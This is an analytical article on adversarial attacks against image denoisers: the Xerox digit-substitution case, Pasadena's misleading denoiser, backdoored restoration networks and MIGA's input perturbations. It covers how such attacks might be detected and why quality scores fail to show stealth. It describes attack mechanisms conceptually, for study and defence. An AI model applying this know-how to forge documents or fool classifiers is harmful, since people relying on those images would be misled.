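# Detecting adversarial attacks on denoisers by visual inspection and by input rejection

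## What an attack on a denoiser is, and what detecting it means

A denoiser is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a noisy image or recording and estimates the clean version. Phone cameras use denoisers on pictures taken in poor light, and developers also use them to clean the input to systems for driving, medical diagnosis and satellite imagery. The result goes to a person, or to another model that classifies it or extracts its text. An adversarial attack deliberately tampers with the denoiser or its input so that the result looks clean but its content, or the next model's output, is wrong. Detecting the attack means that a person or a program identifies it in time to reject the image or recording.

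### The Xerox scanners

One well-documented case of a clean picture with false content involved no attacker and, strictly speaking, no denoiser. In July 2013 a company scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and printed it again. The printout labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the visibly much larger room next to it as 14. The computer scientist David Kriesel, in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, traced the fault to compression. To keep files small, the machine's software cut the page into small patches, grouped the ones it matched as identical, stored one patch per group and used it in place of the others. With loose matching, the software could group a 6 with 8s and replace it with a sharp 8 copied from elsewhere on the same page. In a cost table, the machine turned a 65 into an 85.

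Xerox had given some warning of this. Francis Tse, a principal engineer at the company, pointed to a message next to the quality settings in the machines' web interface: "character substitution errors may occur with some originals." People who scanned at the machine itself never saw it. The mode it applied to was called "normal", which gave no hint of the problem, and according to Kriesel, in *Conference call with Xerox*, nobody at any level of Xerox's customer support knew about it. The warning also turned out to be too narrow. Kriesel, in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*, got swapped digits at 300 dots per inch in every mode the machine offered, and Rick Dastin, in *Update on Scanning Issue*, admitted for Xerox that a software bug was to blame. Xerox (2013) still maintained that the errors arose with "stress documents" (small print, stray pixels, pages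 scanned several times) and only when scanning to a file, not when copying. Kriesel disputed the claim about stress documents, writing that the errors could also affect characters that were perfectly readable on the original.

The bug was eight years old by then and, according to reseller figures, affected hundreds of thousands of machines. Users missed it for so long because bad scans normally look bad, and a crisp but wrong 8 gives people no reason to look twice, as blur would. The errors in Kriesel's examples came to light through knowledge from outside the digit, namely the relative size of two rooms and a column of costs that should have risen from top to bottom. Without the paper original, nobody could settle a dispute. Kriesel told Xerox that if he called such a scan incorrect, the company could not prove him wrong, and according to his notes, its engineer agreed.

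### The chain, and where the attacker stands

Swap the compression for a denoiser, add somebody who wants the digit to change, and the accident becomes an attack. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MIGA*, whose own attack alters the input so that an ordinary denoiser changes the content, describe the chain in a few symbols. A clean image x picks up noise η, and x + η is the raw input. The denoiser D turns it into the denoised output D(x + η), which ought to be close to x. The downstream model F takes that output and returns an answer. The right answer, C, is the one that belongs to the clean image. An attacker who works on the input adds a small perturbation δ and wants

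F(D(x + η + δ)) ≠ C

with two side conditions: δ is too faint to see, and the denoised output still looks clean.

Nobody in the chain ever holds x. (If they did, they would not need a denoiser.) So no check can simply compare the output with the truth, and whoever wants to catch the attack has to look somewhere else:

- at the raw input on its own, before the denoiser runs;
- at the denoised output on its own, which is what a person usually gets;
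- at the raw input and the denoised output side by side;
- at the downstream model's answer, with its confidence if it reports one;
- at the answer next to a picture, raw or denoised;
- at something outside the chain altogether, such as a second sensor, a map or the original sheet of paper.

Ordinary design decisions rule out several of these. If a system deletes the raw input to save storage, nobody can compare the output with it. If a system passes the answer straight to the next program, nobody sees the answer and the picture together.

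An attacker can compromise this chain by supplying the denoiser. Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2020) built such a denoiser in *Pasadena*. It cleans up the picture but also makes a classifier mislabel it. Inspecting the raw input won't reveal this attack, because the input hasn't been tampered with. The owner would have to test the software, for instance by running the suspect denoiser and a trusted one on the same pictures and comparing the downstream model's outputs.

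An attacker can instead leave the denoiser alone and alter its input, as Li and colleagues do. An audit of the software then finds no tampering, and the same copy works properly on everyone else's images. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (2023) describes an earlier attack of this kind, in which perturbing a noisy image had an obvious effect on the denoised result, while perturbing a clean one had little. The attack seems to rely on the noise, which makes inspecting the raw input difficult because a faint perturbation is hardest to see in noise.

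A person can still see the true content in the raw input. If the attacker supplied the denoiser, the input is unaltered, and if the attacker altered the input, the change is faint by design. How much this helps the defender depends on what went wrong downstream.

### Wrong for people, or wrong only for the model

In a visible content change, a person looking at the denoised output sees something different from the original, such as another digit. In a model-only change, a person still sees the right content, but the downstream model produces the wrong output. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a denoised photograph was clearer than the input and still obviously showed a moped, but the classifier labelled it a comic book.

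The condition F(D(x + η + δ)) ≠ C covers both, which is convenient for the attacker's mathematics and not much help to anybody trying to notice. Li and colleagues speak of altered "semantics" in either case and take a drop in a classifier's accuracy as a sign of it. But a classifier can change its answer while the picture goes on meaning exactly what it meant before to a human being. For inspection the difference is large:

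| What the inspector looks at | Visible content change (a 6 became an 8) | Model-only change (moped labelled "comic book") |
|---|---|---|
| Denoised output alone | Nothing odd | Nothing odd |
| Raw input beside denoised output | The digits disagree, if the raw input is legible | Both show a moped |
| Answer beside denoised output | Both are 8 | The label contradicts the picture |
| Answer beside raw input | They disagree, if the raw input is legible | The label contradicts the picture, if the raw input is legible |

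To detect a visible change, an inspector needs to compare the denoised picture with the raw input. Comparing the denoised picture with the model's answer doesn't help, because the model correctly reads the false 8 as an 8. For a model-only change, the raw input adds nothing to the denoised picture, and the inspector needs to compare the model's answer with what they see.

The bottom row combines the advantages of both in principle, but it depends on a person being able to read the raw input. People run denoisers on images that are hard to read, and the noisier the raw input, the less a person can tell from it. A person can see a 6 in a raw scan with light noise, but when the noise is heavy, the denoised output is partly a guess, and so is the person's verdict on it. Comparing images also takes labour, and a pipeline that handles thousands of images an hour has nobody to do it because it was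 automated to avoid that work.

### What quality scores measure

Researchers who attack denoisers usually report how clean the results look, and they report it with quality metrics. Four of these come up repeatedly.

| Metric | Needs the original? | Better score | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) | Yes | Higher | The average squared difference between corresponding pixels, converted to decibels |
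| SSIM (structural similarity) | Yes | Higher (1 for identical images) | How well brightness, contrast and pattern agree, one small window at a time |
| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Yes | Lower (0 for identical images) | The distance between the two images' features inside a trained neural network |
| BRISQUE (blind/referenceless image spatial quality evaluator) | No | Lower | How far the image's pixel statistics stray from those of undistorted photographs |

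None of these scores records a person looking at anything. PSNR shows the gap most plainly, since one can do the sum by hand. For ordinary 8-bit images, whose pixel values run from 0 to 255, it is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared pixel difference. Take a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in which one 6 has become an 8, and suppose the extra stroke turns 50 white pixels black. The MSE is 50 × 255² / 1,000,000, so the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(20,000), or about 43 decibels. When Li and colleagues ran four denoisers on noisy photographs without any attack, the results averaged between 22 and 24. By this measure the scan with the wrong digit is superb. SSIM and LPIPS weigh differences in other ways, but they too average over the whole image, and one pen stroke on a large page hardly moves them.

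An attacker can also optimise for the score itself. The attack by Li and colleagues minimises, among other things, a perceptual difference computed from the features of a trained network, which is close to what LPIPS measures. Their statement that the attack "remains undetected" rests on LPIPS values of about 0.01 between the perturbed and unperturbed raw inputs. These values are decent evidence that the perturbation is faint, but they do not show whether a person or a detector would notice it. The attacked outputs also score higher on PSNR than the unattacked ones (30.77 decibels against 22.36 with the denoiser Restormer).

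The scores differ in how well they match human perception. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images* (Dai, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reviews experiments in which simple measures of pixel distance were poor models of human vision. It also cites a large human evaluation in which a less common metric, most apparent distortion, came closest to what viewers reported.

Results can differ when viewers are actually asked. *SCOOTER* (2025) showed 346 participants images from six "unrestricted" attacks, which don't limit how much the pixels change and so depend on the result looking authentic. Three of the attacks shift colours, and three use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. All six failed to produce imperceptible images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, consistently flagged the altered images from four of the six. The study did not involve denoisers, so the result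 does not carry over directly, but it is a reason not to take imperceptibility on trust.

### Testing whether people notice

In a forced-choice test, the viewer sees two pictures and has to say which one was altered. "Don't know" is not an option, so someone who sees no difference has to guess and is right about half the time, which makes the chance level 50%. With four pictures, one of them altered, it would be 25%. In an ABX test, a design familiar from audio, the participant gets A, then B, then X, which is a copy of A or B, and has to say which one X matches. The chance level is again 50%.

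ABX measures whether a person can perceive any difference between two images. Somebody could score 100% on a crisp 6 and a crisp 8 without knowing which digit was originally written. Forced choice tests whether the viewer can recognise the fake, and with two equally crisp digits there is no obvious reason why anyone should do better than 50%. ABX is the better test for showing that a perturbation is invisible, since it is harder for the attacker to pass, but it reveals little about whether people would catch a false scan.

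Lucky guesses make viewers' scores higher than the share of alterations they noticed. If viewers in a two-picture test spot a share s of the alterations and guess on the rest, their expected score is s + (1 − s)/2, so 75% correct corresponds to spotting half. In a small test, a score can also be well above 50% by chance. Someone who guesses every time gets 60 or more right out of 100 about 3% of the time.

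Both designs make the inspector's task easier than it would be in practice. The participant knows that one picture in each pair differs from the other and can compare them, whereas a clerk with a scanned invoice has one picture and no reason to suspect it. A test with single pictures is closer to the clerk's situation, but it has no fixed chance level, because the result depends on how readily the viewer calls a picture altered. Someone who calls every picture altered catches every attack, so the test has to report both the detection rate (the share of attacked inputs that the viewer flags) and the false alarm rate (the share of ordinary inputs flagged). The same two measures apply to detection software.

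### Four ways to refuse an input

"The system would reject it" can mean at least four things.

A quality check rejects inputs that are too poor to use, such as blurred or dark images. It is unlikely to reject an attacked image that still looks clean.

Abstention means that the downstream model gives no answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. This is useful for unclear images. It works against an attack only if the model's confidence in the wrong answer is below the threshold, and an attacker who can compute that confidence can try to raise it.

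A detector is software meant to distinguish attacked inputs from ordinary ones. Dai sorts detectors by what they examine. Some test whether the model's answer changes after adding randomness or slightly processing the input, on the theory that attacked inputs often lie just across the boundary between two answers. Others examine which pixels influenced the answer, or whether the input fits the statistics of ordinary data.

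A cross-check compares the result with another source, such as a second sensor, a database or last year's record. It is the only one of the four that does not depend on the suspect picture alone. People caught the Xerox errors in roughly this way, although they needed only the rest of the same page for comparison.

Only the detector specifically targets attacks, and readers could easily assume the others do more than anyone has shown. For example, a system that rejects one image in ten for blur would have a rejection step, but that rate would not be evidence of how it treats sharp images with false content. The only way to find out is to test it on such images.

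### What an alarm is worth

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. (These numbers are illustrative; the real rate of attacks on denoisers is unknown.) Out of a million inputs, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 alarms are real. A person investigating the alarms has to check about 106 for every attack found, and will probably stop taking them seriously well before then.

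In general, with detection rate d, false alarm rate f and a share p of attacks among the inputs, the share of alarms that are real is

d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Improving d barely helps. Even if a detector caught every attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, because ordinary inputs vastly outnumber attacks and some of them trigger false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate f would have to drop from one in 100 to roughly one in 10,500. If attacks were more common, at one input in 100, about 49% of the original detector's alarms would be real. The same software might therefore be worth having at a checkpoint that people actively try to fool, but a nuisance on an office scanner.

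A second check on the flagged inputs can remove most of the false alarms, provided that it fails for different reasons. If it has the same error rates as the detector and its errors are independent, about 90 of the 95 real alarms survive it and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms are real. It also misses about five more attacks. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Two detectors that examine the same denoised picture may well wrongly flag the same ordinary images, and an adaptive attacker, who knows the detectors and designs the attack around them, will look for a perturbation that gets past both.

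## Pasadena: a denoiser built to mislead a classifier

Someone who supplies denoising software has an advantage over most attackers, because people expect the software to change the picture. *Pasadena*, first posted by Cheng and colleagues in July 2020 and last revised in August 2021, seems to describe the first attack built to exploit this expectation, which they call an "adversarial denoise attack". Earlier attacks on classifiers added a disturbance to the image, so a noisy photograph came out noisier rather than cleaner.

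The Pasadena paper also suggests using the attack to protect pictures from unwanted recognition by software. The owner of a picture runs the attack on it, and people who look at the picture still see what it shows.

### How it works

Pasadena builds on a type of denoiser that computes each pixel as a weighted sum of the noisy pixels around it. In a patch of plain sky, good weights are nearly equal, so the random errors largely cancel out. Near the edge of a roof, a good denoiser gives most of the weight to neighbours on the same side of the edge, which keeps it sharp. An existing neural network, the kernel prediction network, computes these weights for every pixel.

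Pasadena adds a second set of weights, chosen to mislead the classifier, and mixes the two:

new pixel p = Σ (noisy neighbour q) × [M_p · a_pq + (1 − M_p) · n_pq]

Here n is a denoising weight, a is a misleading weight, and M_p is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of each goes into pixel p. Another neural network, an edge detector, produces M_p by marking the outlines in the picture. M is high along the edges and low over most of the image, which therefore gets mostly ordinary denoising.

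Edges are useful to the attacker because changing the denoiser's weights there can change a pixel a lot. Suppose a pixel on the bright side of an edge has the value 200 and the neighbours across the edge have the value 40. Ordinary denoising weights keep the pixel near 200, but weights that take a quarter from the dark side lower it to 160. In plain sky the neighbours are nearly equal, so any weights that add up to one give about the same result. Cheng and colleagues add that most classifiers are vulnerable at edges, so an attack there is more likely to work on a classifier the attacker has never seen. In their photograph of a panda, the changes sit where black fur meets white. A person still sees a panda, but the classifier labels it "bobtail", a breed of sheepdog.

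Two aims compete in the choice of the misleading weights. Pasadena maximises

λ · J₁ − (1 − λ) · J₂

where J₁ is the classifier's error, which grows as the classifier gives the right label less probability, and J₂ is the distance between the misleading weights and the denoising weights. The number λ sets the balance. A larger λ favours fooling the classifier, and a smaller one favours a clean picture. J₂ is only a stand-in for a clean picture, since it compares two sets of weights and takes no account of what a viewer would notice.

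The software repeats this calculation for every photograph. It also needs access to the inner workings of a classifier, either the one under attack or a substitute.

### How often it succeeds, and at what cost to the picture

For their main experiments, Cheng and colleagues added Gaussian noise, a standard imitation of sensor noise, to photographs like those in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures. They computed the attack on each of three classifiers, and it succeeded on 100% of the pictures when tested on the same classifier. On other classifiers, the resulting pictures succeeded about 73 to 81% of the time, or 77 to 87% for a second set of photographs from a 2021 competition. The attack was considerably weaker in an earlier version of the paper, which reported 88 to 94% on the attacked classifiers and 63 to 73% on others.

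When the denoiser is used to protect pictures, its success rates against other classifiers matter most, because the owner of a picture rarely knows which software will examine it. With success rates of 73 to 81%, that software would still recognise roughly one picture in four or five.

The attack's best success rates on other classifiers also came at the strongest setting, where the SSIM against the clean original was only about 0.4. Another weighting of the two aims gave better picture quality, with an SSIM of 0.54, and 99% success, but that success was measured on the classifier the attack was computed for.

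One alternative to Pasadena is to denoise the picture properly and then apply a standard attack to the result. Cheng and colleagues tried this with eight attacks. On the classifier used to compute them, two of the attacks scored better than Pasadena on picture quality at a similar success rate. Both did worse on other classifiers, and one of them, the Carlini-Wagner attack, fooled those only about half the time.

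Heavier noise had a similar effect. Pasadena still succeeded every time on the classifier it was computed for, but its success on another classifier fell from 84% to 58% as the noise increased. This helps an inspector somewhat, since heavy noise also makes the raw input hard for a person to read.

Another experiment used Tiny-ImageNet-C, a set of small photographs artificially damaged in several ways, each at five levels of severity. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light, impulse noise gives scattered pixels the wrong values, and speckle is a graininess common in medical images. The table gives results at the mildest and most severe levels of each, for attacks computed on the classifier ResNet-101 and also tried on another, EfficientNet.

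| Noise | SSIM of the noisy input | SSIM after Pasadena | Success on ResNet-101 | Success on EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot, mildest | 0.828 | 0.844 | 82.3% | 25.6% |
| Shot, heaviest | 0.462 | 0.540 | 47.6% | 23.7% |
| Impulse, mildest | 0.833 | 0.833 | 81.8% | 29.0% |
| Impulse, heaviest | 0.389 | 0.464 | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Speckle, mildest | 0.869 | 0.865 | 80.3% | 20.9% |
| Speckle, heaviest | 0.429 | 0.546 | 54.6% | 26.0% |

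The denoiser usually improves the image, especially when it is very noisy. With the mildest speckle, it makes the image slightly worse, which is odd for a denoiser and might make a careful user suspicious. The attack's success rate on the second classifier is also far below the 73 to 81% of the main experiments.

### Is it stealthy?

The paper's full title describes the attack as "stealthy", but the measurements show only that the output is usually cleaner than the noisy input. They don't show that nobody could tell it from an ordinary denoised picture, because a denoiser that removed only half the noise would also produce something cleaner than the input. Settling the question would require comparing Pasadena's output with that of the same denoiser without the attack, and Cheng and colleagues give the latter's quality only as dots on a chart.

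The Pasadena paper reports no tests with human observers or with a detector. The researchers did look at example pictures themselves. The rival attack with the best PSNR and SSIM still left obvious marks on a panda's face, and several others left conspicuous noise textures although their scores were similar to Pasadena's. Good scores therefore can't show that Pasadena's changes are invisible, and the claim rests on the researchers' own view of a small number of examples. The earlier version of the paper also concedes that in pictures full of edges the attack spreads over the whole image and the quality drops.

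This gap is common in the field. Pasadena limits how many neighbours go into each pixel but sets no fixed limit on how far the pixel may change, so it resembles the "unrestricted" attacks that *SCOOTER* tested on people. According to *How Real Is Real?* (2024), which first proposed that testing method, few publications on such attacks include any human evaluation, and none of those evaluations gave statistically significant results.

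The only defence that Cheng and colleagues tried was adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on attacked pictures so that it learns to label them correctly. Pasadena still succeeded 98.5% of the time when they computed the attack on the adversarially trained classifier itself. The training helped more when they computed the attack on other classifiers, lowering its success rate from 78–81% to 51–55%. But adversarial training doesn't flag attacked pictures, so when it fails, the user gets a wrong label and no warning.

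No later study seems to have shown Pasadena's pictures to viewers or run a detector on them.

### Auditing the denoiser

An inspector could run the suspect denoiser and a trusted one on the same picture and subtract one output from the other. The difference should show up along the edges, where Pasadena makes most of its changes. But two benign denoisers may well differ there too, since edges are hard to reconstruct, so it is easier to compare the labels the classifier gives the two outputs.

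Defenders can also audit the software before anyone installs it. Li and colleagues object that Pasadena needs a custom denoiser, which gives the defender something to examine. The published version should be easy to catch because its code has to contain or call a classifier, which a denoiser doesn't need. It also attacks every picture, so a short test with known photographs would expose it. Even at a 73% success rate, the chance that ten pictures all keep the right label is about two in a million, if the pictures are independent.

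A more careful attacker would avoid both mistakes. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, trained the attack into the model itself. They used super-resolution models, which produce a detailed picture from a coarse one and occupy the same place in the chain as a denoiser. They point out that people routinely download such models ready-made or pay others to adjust them. A trained network consists of millions of numbers, so it has no suspicious lines of code to find. Their models are meant to make a classifier label warplanes as tractor trailers and to leave everything else alone.

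They trained a benign version of each model alongside the malicious one, a comparison missing from the Pasadena figures. In the most successful case, with a classifier that distinguishes five kinds of object, the two versions had the same SSIM (0.85), and the malicious one had a slightly higher PSNR. The classifier labelled 80% of the warplanes as tractor trailers after the malicious model had denoised them, against 4% after the benign one, while accuracy on the other classes was 98% for both. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy could miss this, because if one picture in a hundred shows a warplane, overall accuracy drops by less than one percentage point. The auditor has to check each class separately and have enough examples of each.

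The attack works less well against a classifier that distinguishes 20 classes. The same type of denoising model caused the classifier to label 26% of the warplanes as tractor trailers and to mislabel 60% overall. The SSIM fell from 0.84 to 0.48, and the images had visible artefacts and distorted colours. Even in the five-class case, Duba-Sullivan and colleagues noticed faint artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds when they compared the two versions side by side. They did not ask outside viewers to inspect the images, tested no defences and tried only one pair of classes.

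Testing every class still won't find a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In *I2I Backdoor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into five image-restoration networks that they used as denoisers. On ordinary pictures, the accuracy of three classifiers differed by less than 1.5 percentage points between backdoored and clean denoisers. On pictures with the trigger, the attack succeeded 72 to 86% of the time. *BadSR* (2025) describes similar results for super-resolution. A backdoor attacker has to get the trigger into the input, which Pasadena doesn't require.

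Jiang and colleagues tested a detector on a cruder version of their attack, in which the trigger makes the denoiser replace the whole picture with an unrelated image of a bug. They adapted STRIP, a method for finding triggers in the input to classifiers. It overlays the suspect picture with many clean ones, 400 in this case, and runs each mixture through the model. If a trigger is present and survives the overlaying, the outputs should look alike. But the overlaying destroyed this trigger, and the scores of triggered and ordinary pictures were too similar to separate. Anyone who looked at the denoiser's output would still have seen the bug. Further training on clean pictures, a common way to repair a suspect model, did not remove the backdoor.

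LPIPS scores may also be a poor guide to stealth. Jiang and colleagues used LPIPS to rank seven kinds of trigger by how little they changed the input. A 16-by-16-pixel patch in the corner of a 128-by-128 picture scored best, though a person would probably spot it sooner than most of the others. They suggest that LPIPS may be less sensitive to small local changes.

A backdoor affects only triggered pictures, so the operator would have to keep comparing the denoiser with a trusted one in daily use, running both on every picture and flagging those where the classifier's labels disagree. This roughly doubles the computation needed for denoising and assumes that the second model doesn't react to the same trigger. It would also produce false alarms whenever two denoisers without backdoors lead the classifier to different labels, and Cheng and colleagues give no figure for how often that happens.

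## MIGA: an altered input that makes an ordinary denoiser change the content

Comparing a suspect denoiser with a trusted one can expose tampered software. The comparison offers less protection against Li and colleagues' Mutual Information-Guided Attack (MIGA), which alters the input and leaves the denoiser unchanged. The denoised picture then looks clean, but its content or label is wrong.

Li and colleagues introduce the idea with a drawing of a road sign. In the drawing, a cruder attack spoils the denoised picture and the system responds with an "Unrecognized Image Warning", but under MIGA the picture comes out clean and no warning appears. They assume that a clean picture would set off no warning; they didn't build or test a system that issues one. Their experiments measured how clean the outputs were and how often other software misread them, and none ran a driving system.

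Nearly everything known about MIGA comes from this one paper. Li and colleagues posted it on 10 March 2025 and replaced it with a second version the next day. In October 2025 the DBLP bibliography still listed it as a preprint. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

### How the attack works

The attack software starts from a noisy picture and adjusts the perturbation step by step to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

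total = change to the input + flaws in the output + information shared with the original

The input penalty grows with the difference between the original and altered noisy pictures, which keeps the perturbation faint. The output penalty grows with the difference between the denoised picture and a clean reference, which keeps the result clear. The last penalty is meant to capture mutual information, or how much one picture reveals about the other. The software estimates it differently depending on whether the attacker knows the downstream task.

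If the attacker knows the task and has the classifier, the software increases the classifier's error without aiming for a particular wrong label. If the task is unknown, the attacker supplies a second picture with false content of their choice, such as the same scene with different words in it. This picture becomes the reference for the output, and a small neural network trained to judge whether two pictures have the same content provides the last penalty.

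For the known task, MIGA raises the classifier's error, which doesn't guarantee a loss of mutual information. Li and colleagues offer a proof that a higher error means less information about the right label in the denoised picture. They measure the lost information by the classifier's uncertainty, and they assume that the probability taken from the right label spreads evenly over the wrong ones. That assumption fails when the classifier makes a confident mistake. Suppose it gives three labels the probabilities 98%, 1% and 1%, with the right label first, and an attack swaps the first two. The error (the negative logarithm of the right label's probability) rises from 0.02 to 4.6, but the uncertainty stays at 0.16 bits. In this setting MIGA is therefore an ordinary attack on a classifier, computed through a denoiser, with the added condition that the picture be clean.

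The assumption also matters to a defender because, if it held, the classifier would assign low confidence to its wrong answers and could abstain. Li and colleagues report accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't show whether abstention would help.

The attacker needs a good deal of access. Noise is random, and the software computes each perturbation for one particular noisy picture, so the attacker has to change the file after the camera produces it and before the denoiser runs. In the experiments, the software also had the clean original, which someone forging a scan of their own document could have, but someone tapping into a car's camera would not.

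Checking the input file for changes could stop some of these attackers. *RefSR-Adv* (2026), which describes an attack on super-resolution models, notes that altering the input fails where a system verifies a digital signature or a hash (a short fingerprint of the file). Its attack avoids the check by changing a second image that some of these models use and that users rarely see. An ordinary denoiser has no second image to change. But a signature proves only that nobody changed the file after signing, so it doesn't help if the attacker is the person who submits the document.

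### Better scores and worse labels

For the known task, Li and colleagues used ImageNet-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and the classifier ResNet-50. The classifier labelled 99.46% of the clean photographs correctly and 83.00% of the noisy ones. The main text says the added noise had a variance of 50, which would make it barely visible, but an appendix says it had a standard deviation of 50, which would make it heavy. The noisy photographs had a PSNR of 17.65 decibels, whereas a variance of 50 would give about 31, so the noise must have been heavy.

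I-FGSM, the cruder attack in this comparison, is a standard method that Li and colleagues used to make the denoised picture less clear. The table gives PSNR in decibels and the classifier's accuracy after denoising.

| Denoiser | PSNR, no attack | PSNR, I-FGSM | PSNR, MIGA | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, I-FGSM | Accuracy, MIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restormer | 22.36 | 15.98 | 30.77 | 89.85% | 64.77% | 51.54% |
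| Xformer | 23.63 | 16.04 | 25.64 | 84.73% | 39.23% | 35.23% |
| PromptIR | 22.83 | 11.94 | 24.20 | 85.77% | 34.77% | 21.31% |
| AFM | 23.01 | 16.09 | 31.28 | 86.43% | 70.27% | 42.99% |

With Restormer, the classifier's accuracy falls from 89.85% to 51.54% on the attacked pictures. Accuracy is lowest with PromptIR, at 21.31%. Li and colleagues included AFM as an adversarially robust denoiser, and it holds up better than the others against I-FGSM. Against MIGA, however, accuracy with AFM drops to 42.99%, lower than with Restormer.

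I-FGSM, the cruder attack, is also better at fooling the classifier than the paper's example pictures suggest. In those examples the classifier still recognises a truck and a leopard after I-FGSM, but with Xformer the two attacks are only four points apart. MIGA's main advantage is its clean output. After I-FGSM, all four denoisers produce pictures with a lower PSNR than the noisy input, so a check for poor quality might well reject them.

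By contrast, MIGA's pictures have a higher PSNR than even the ordinary denoised ones for all four denoisers. With Restormer, the gain is 8.4 decibels, so the mean squared error is about a seventh as large. Ranking the outputs by PSNR would therefore usually put the attacked picture first.

This is partly by construction, because the output penalty includes the squared pixel difference from the clean original, the same quantity that PSNR expresses in decibels. A denoiser normally has to estimate what the noise has hidden. Here the perturbation supplies information from the original that an ordinary input lacks.

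Li and colleagues also ran the attack with one penalty removed at a time. Without the penalty that targets the label, accuracy recovered to 86.04%, but the output's LPIPS stayed at 0.26, better than Restormer's 0.38 with no attack. The quality gain therefore doesn't depend on the harm, and LPIPS can't be used to tell whether the attack has done any harm. Without the output penalty, LPIPS rose to 0.37, about the same as with no attack, which suggests that the gain comes from the clean reference. However, removing the input penalty raised LPIPS almost as much, to 0.36, and the clean reference doesn't explain that.

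PSNR is a weak guide to the classifier's performance, even without an attack. When there is no attack, Restormer has the lowest PSNR of the four denoisers but gives the highest classification accuracy. *Noise-Free One-Step LoRA for Task-Driven Image Restoration with Diffusion Priors* (2026) states more generally that image restoration methods that minimise distortion may reach a higher PSNR, but that this can be a poor indicator of performance on the downstream task.

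Li and colleagues call the attacked outputs "semantically altered". In their examples, the classifier labels a leopard as a Maltese dog and a truck as a car. But the output penalty pulls the picture towards the clean photograph, and on average the attacked outputs are closer to the originals than ordinary denoised pictures are. A person would almost certainly still see a leopard. The ImageNet-10 results are therefore probably model-only changes, although nobody tested this with viewers. An inspector should notice that "Maltese dog" is wrong, but one in a hurry might accept "car" for a picture of a truck.

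Most of the damage appears only after denoising. Without a denoiser, the classifier labelled 71 to 75% of the perturbed pictures correctly, not far below the 83% for ordinary noisy pictures. Comparing the classifier's labels before and after denoising could therefore help detect the attack.

### Different words in the picture

The text experiments produce a change that people could see. Li and colleagues took 404 cropped photographs from Tampered-IC13, a collection of real scenes in which somebody has altered the text, and tried to make the denoiser turn the original text into the altered version. Text-recognition software then read the denoised pictures. ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1, measured how closely each reading matched the altered text, based on the longest sequence the two share.

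The score was 0.57 without an attack because the original and altered texts overlap considerably. MIGA raised it to 0.83 with Xformer and AFM and to 0.77 with the other two denoisers. ROUGE-L counts partial matches, so a score of 0.83 doesn't mean that the attack changed 83% of the words. The effect is clearer in a second set, where the researchers placed short strings of letters and digits on patches of smartphone photographs. The true and false strings had little in common, and MIGA raised the score from 0.15 to between 0.54 and 0.75.

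Cruder attacks destroyed the text. After I-FGSM with Xformer, the match with the altered text in Tampered-IC13 fell to 0.28, half its level without an attack. CosPGD did worse, even when Li and colleagues gave it the altered pictures as targets. Its output was fairly clean, with a PSNR of 22.80, but its ROUGE-L score was only 0.12.

Only text-recognition software read the output images, but the attack probably changed the words for human readers too. The output penalty pulls the picture towards one that contains the false text, and the words visibly change in the published examples, in one case from "Bookshop" to "Intended".

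Li and colleagues do not report a ROUGE-L score for the noisy inputs, so it is unclear whether even software could read the true word in them, let alone an inspector comparing the two pictures.

The runs with one penalty removed support this distinction between labels and words. Without the input penalty, ROUGE-L in the text experiment rose to 0.92, but the perturbation became conspicuous (LPIPS 0.38) and the false text showed in the picture before any denoising. In the classification experiment, the perturbation stayed at 0.01 without the same penalty. Changing a word takes a larger perturbation than changing a label, and the attacker has to limit it to keep it hidden.

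The paper is inconsistent about which image the PSNR figures in the text experiments are measured against. One sentence in an appendix gives the original clean image, and another gives the reference picture, which in these experiments would be the one with the false text. The results table shows that the original was used, because it lists the original's PSNR as infinite, which happens only when an image is compared with itself.

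So the quality scores in the text experiments compare an image showing false text with one showing the true text, and the denoised image often scores higher under attack than without it. On the smartphone patches, the PSNR with Xformer rose from 31.70 without an attack to 34.84 with it, although the characters were wrong. A cleaner background over the whole patch raised the score more than a few false strokes lowered it. Restormer and AFM also scored higher under attack, while PromptIR scored much lower. On Tampered-IC13, PSNR with Xformer fell slightly, from 27.57 to 25.91, while LPIPS improved from 0.30 to 0.15.

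The attack was much less effective when the aim was to edit a picture according to an instruction, for example to add an object. The CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits a text, rose from 0.23 before the attack to 0.24 after it with every denoiser. Li and colleagues count this as a success, but they don't report the score for properly edited pictures, so it is hard to tell whether a gain of 0.01 means anything. The attack did change the pictures, since the PSNR with Xformer dropped by about ten decibels. One possible reason for the weak result is that these inputs contained little noise. Their PSNR was 34.56 before denoising, against about 24 for the text pictures, and an attacker may be able to change less when the denoiser has little noise to remove.

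In a final experiment, the target was a version of the picture in another artistic style. With Xformer, the attack reduced the measured distance from that style from 23.75, the score after ordinary denoising, to 9.10. But the clean originals scored 74.58, so adding noise and removing it without an attack had already reduced the distance by more than the attack did.

### Whether anyone would notice

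In an appendix, Li and colleagues strengthen the claim that the attack goes undetected, calling the perturbations "undetectable to the human eye". They did not test this on people.

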